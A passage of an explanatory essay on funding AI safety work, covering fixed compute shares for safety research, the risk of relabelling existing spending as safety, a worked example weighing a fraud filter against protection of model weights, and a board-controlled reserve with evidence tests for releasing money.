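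The answer also changes if research already takes more than about 64% of computing power, because losing one percentage point then slows research less. Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts imply that at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 served paying customers. Because at least 73% went to other uses, Gan concludes that extra safety work should take computing power from capability research. But the 73% includes spending on free users, so research's share could be below 64%.

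### What the model assumes

The probabilities in the model are assumed judgments about risk, not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which said its figures were illustrative and that it was highly uncertain. The same example put the risk at about 40% under a system of strict safety assessments. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. The split of 50%, 5% and 45% is also assumed.

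The fall from 75% to 51% therefore follows from assuming that safety research works well, and isn't evidence for that assumption. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when capability research does. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant safety share still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Some of the comparisons are more robust than the probabilities. For example, the 63.5% dividing line stays the same whether the baseline chance of catastrophe is 75% or 5%. Gan also tested how much a regulator loses by fixing a constant share before it knows how safety research works, choosing the share by minimax regret across 13 possible cases. In the ten cases where safety research did not also advance capability, this share did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than the best constant share on the same list of options. In this model, a regulator loses little by not knowing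 how productive safety research is, but much more by keeping the share constant. A law could therefore schedule a share that starts high and then falls.

### Problems with fixed shares

An auditor would first have difficulty deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. Developers' own records would not help much at present. Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool, and its estimate of the amount used for safety relied on best-effort labels, as Gan notes.

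The obvious way to exploit the ambiguity is to relabel existing spending as safety. Suppose the developer already spent $100 million a year on preventing fraud and $200 million on making its products reliable. If a law required it to spend $500 million a year on safety, it could count both and comply with only $200 million of new spending.

AI Futures Project would avoid the argument over labels by making companies publish the results of the work and most of the code. A company that did capability research under the safety share would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaks, making the experiments less relevant. The group would let auditors approve exceptions. Publication would work badly for measure B because a detailed account of the developer's defences would help thieves.

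Even spending that everyone accepts as safety work may achieve little. A share measures only what a company spends, and Jones's estimates for a whole country showed that the best amount to spend can be zero if the spending does not work. A share also depends on the size of the company rather than the danger. At 5%, a developer with a $20 billion budget would have $1 billion for safety, enough for measure B. One with a $2 billion budget would have only $100 million, even if its weights were just as dangerous.

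Finally, safety research can speed up capability research. For example, a method for finding a model's mistakes may also help engineers train a better model. AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that its 25% safety share would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research. Only 5% would be left for capability research, so this side effect would double the effective amount. In Gan's model, uncertainty about such effects is the main drawback of fixing a constant share in advance. A regulator that must keep customers' losses within its limit in every case sets the safety share too low, which can leave risk up to 5.9 percentage points above the lowest achievable level.

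### Dividing $410 million

A fixed share determines the size of the safety budget but not what to spend it on. Suppose the developer's safety budget is $410 million a year. Measure A, the fraud filter, costs $20 million, and measure B, protection for the model weights, costs $400 million. Together they cost $10 million more than the budget.

If the finance department ranks the two measures by their financial return to the company, it buys measure A, which saves $2.50 for every dollar spent. The remaining $390 million is not enough for measure B, so it goes to other profitable projects or back to the owners.

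The ranking by benefit to everyone changes across the experts' range of estimates. The net benefit in the table is the yearly harm prevented minus the cost, and measure A's net benefit is always $30 million.

| Yearly chance of theft | Measure B's benefit per dollar | Measure B's net benefit | Higher benefit per dollar | Higher net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 cent | −$395 million | A | A |
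| 1 in 10,000 | About 13 cents | −$350 million | A | A |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.25 | $100 million | A | B |
| 1 in 100 | $12.50 | $4.6 billion | B | B |

The two ways of ranking produce different results when the chance of theft is 1 in 1,000. Measure A has the higher benefit per dollar, but it can use only $20 million. If the developer had twenty such measures, it could spend $400 million on them and gain $1 billion, and ranking by benefit per dollar would be right. With only one, a developer that ranks this way leaves $390 million unspent and forgoes the larger benefit of Measure B. Measure B is the better single purchase if the chance of theft is above about 1 in 1,160, but it has the higher benefit per dollar only above 1 in 500.

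Averaging the four equally credible experts' estimates favours measure B on both rankings, but leaving out the most pessimistic expert favours measure A on both. Ranking by social return therefore corrects for the harm to outsiders but does not resolve the experts' disagreement about probability.

In practice, the developer does not have to choose, because Measure A pays for itself. The department that bears the fraud losses can buy it from its ordinary budget and recover the $20 million in about five months. That leaves the whole $410 million for measures that protect other people at the company's expense. Requiring profitable measures to be funded from ordinary budgets would also prevent some relabelling, because the developer could no longer count a profitable fraud filter towards its safety share.

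### A reserve for unmeasured risks

Measure B would still face competition after measure A moved to another budget. Some harms to outsiders are easy to count, so a team that wants to reduce them can make a stronger case than the team behind measure B. Suppose stricter identity checks on the developer's speech software would cost $50 million a year and save the victims of cloned-voice scams $150 million. A committee would probably fund the checks first, because their benefit is well documented and measure B's is disputed. If enough proposals like this were made each year, measure B would never be funded.

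A reserve would prevent this by setting aside part of the safety budget that the developer cannot spend on well-measured risks. The developer might put $400 million into the reserve and leave $10 million for everything else. It could then no longer afford the identity checks, and the people those checks would have protected would be $100 million a year worse off on balance. The reserve should therefore be just large enough to fund the most serious proposal before the directors. If they reject measure B, the money should go back to the well-measured risks.

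OpenAI's experience suggests that the executives who run research and technology should not control the reserve. Kahn's sources said that the head of research and the chief technology officer were among the executives who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips. They also said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its allocation. The reserve would be safer if it were controlled by a board committee whose members are not paid according to sales or product launches.

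The security team would propose measures, and outside evaluators would examine them. The team should not control the money alone, because it would have little reason to leave any unspent or to admit that a favourite project had failed. The chief executive could overrule the committee only by giving written reasons to the whole board.

Four hundred million dollars would be of little use to the committee if every suitable engineer and chip were committed to the next model, so the directors should also agree in advance how many of each the committee can call on.

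### What evidence should release the money

The developer could open its reserve when a new model crosses a capability threshold, for example when its abilities make its weights worth stealing. The think tank IFP proposes a similar use of thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Developers that crossed one would face incentives to move resources into safety research or into wider use of AI.

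A trigger shows that the danger has grown, but not that a particular measure is worth buying. The committee cannot ask for a reliable probability, since the reserve exists for risks that have none. It can ask for four other things:

- the harm to outsiders could exceed $10 billion;
- the proposal describes each step towards the harm, and no evidence rules any step out;
- the chance at which the measure would break even is within the range that experts can defend;
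- the proposal names a result that would show the measure had failed.

Measure B meets the third test, while measure C, the $40 billion move to underground sites, fails it at any probability.

The fourth test needs some care because measure B is supposed to halve the chance of theft, and a change of that size is hard to detect when thefts rarely succeed. If hired attackers succeeded 1 time in 30 without the measure and 1 time in 60 with it, the test would need about 1,400 attempts in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is too many to be practical. It would be more useful to record each route the attackers used to reach the weights, install the relevant protection and check whether the same route still worked. The committee could release $100 million for the routes already found and the rest as the developer closed them.

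The directors should review the size of the reserve less often than the committee reviews how it is spent. According to Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its allocation of computing power every quarter, so the safety team's share could change each time. The directors could instead fix the size of the reserve for three years, so that they would not cut it because of a weak quarter or a rival's new product. The committee could still review its spending every quarter, and immediately after a break-in or a surprising test result.

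A year without a theft is too little evidence to justify shrinking the reserve. Unspent money should carry over, because otherwise teams would rush to spend it in December. But if no proposal passes the tests for three years, the directors should use the money for something else, such as the identity checks.

### Paying for preparation instead

A different approach is to spend modestly now so that it's possible to act quickly later. AI Futures Project recommends that governments and companies test its proposals before they need them, particularly a minimum safety share of 5% to 20%. They could also choose auditors, agree on the auditors' access, and develop ways to verify how companies use their computers. The group's members disagree about whether to slow development aggressively now, but they all support a moderate trial to build the necessary experience.

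The developer could treat measure B the same way. Suppose it spent $10 million a year on designs, contracts and drills, and paid for the full measure only in years that began with a warning, such as the theft of a rival's weights. If warnings came one year in ten, this would cost $50 million a year on average. If half of all thefts happened in those years, the plan would prevent a quarter of the expected harm and break even if the annual chance of theft were 1 in 5,000.

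Buying measure B immediately would prevent another quarter of the harm for a further $350 million a year, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 1 in 700. If the chance is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 700, preparation is the better choice. The four experts' average estimate is about 1 in 360, so the developer should buy the measure now.

The case for preparation depends heavily on getting a warning. If only one theft in ten happened in a year with a warning, the plan would break even at 1 in 1,000 and would be worse value than buying measure B. Preparation is better suited to dangers that testers can see developing, such as a gradual rise in a model's ability to automate research, than to the theft of weights, where the first sign may come after the weights have been stolen.
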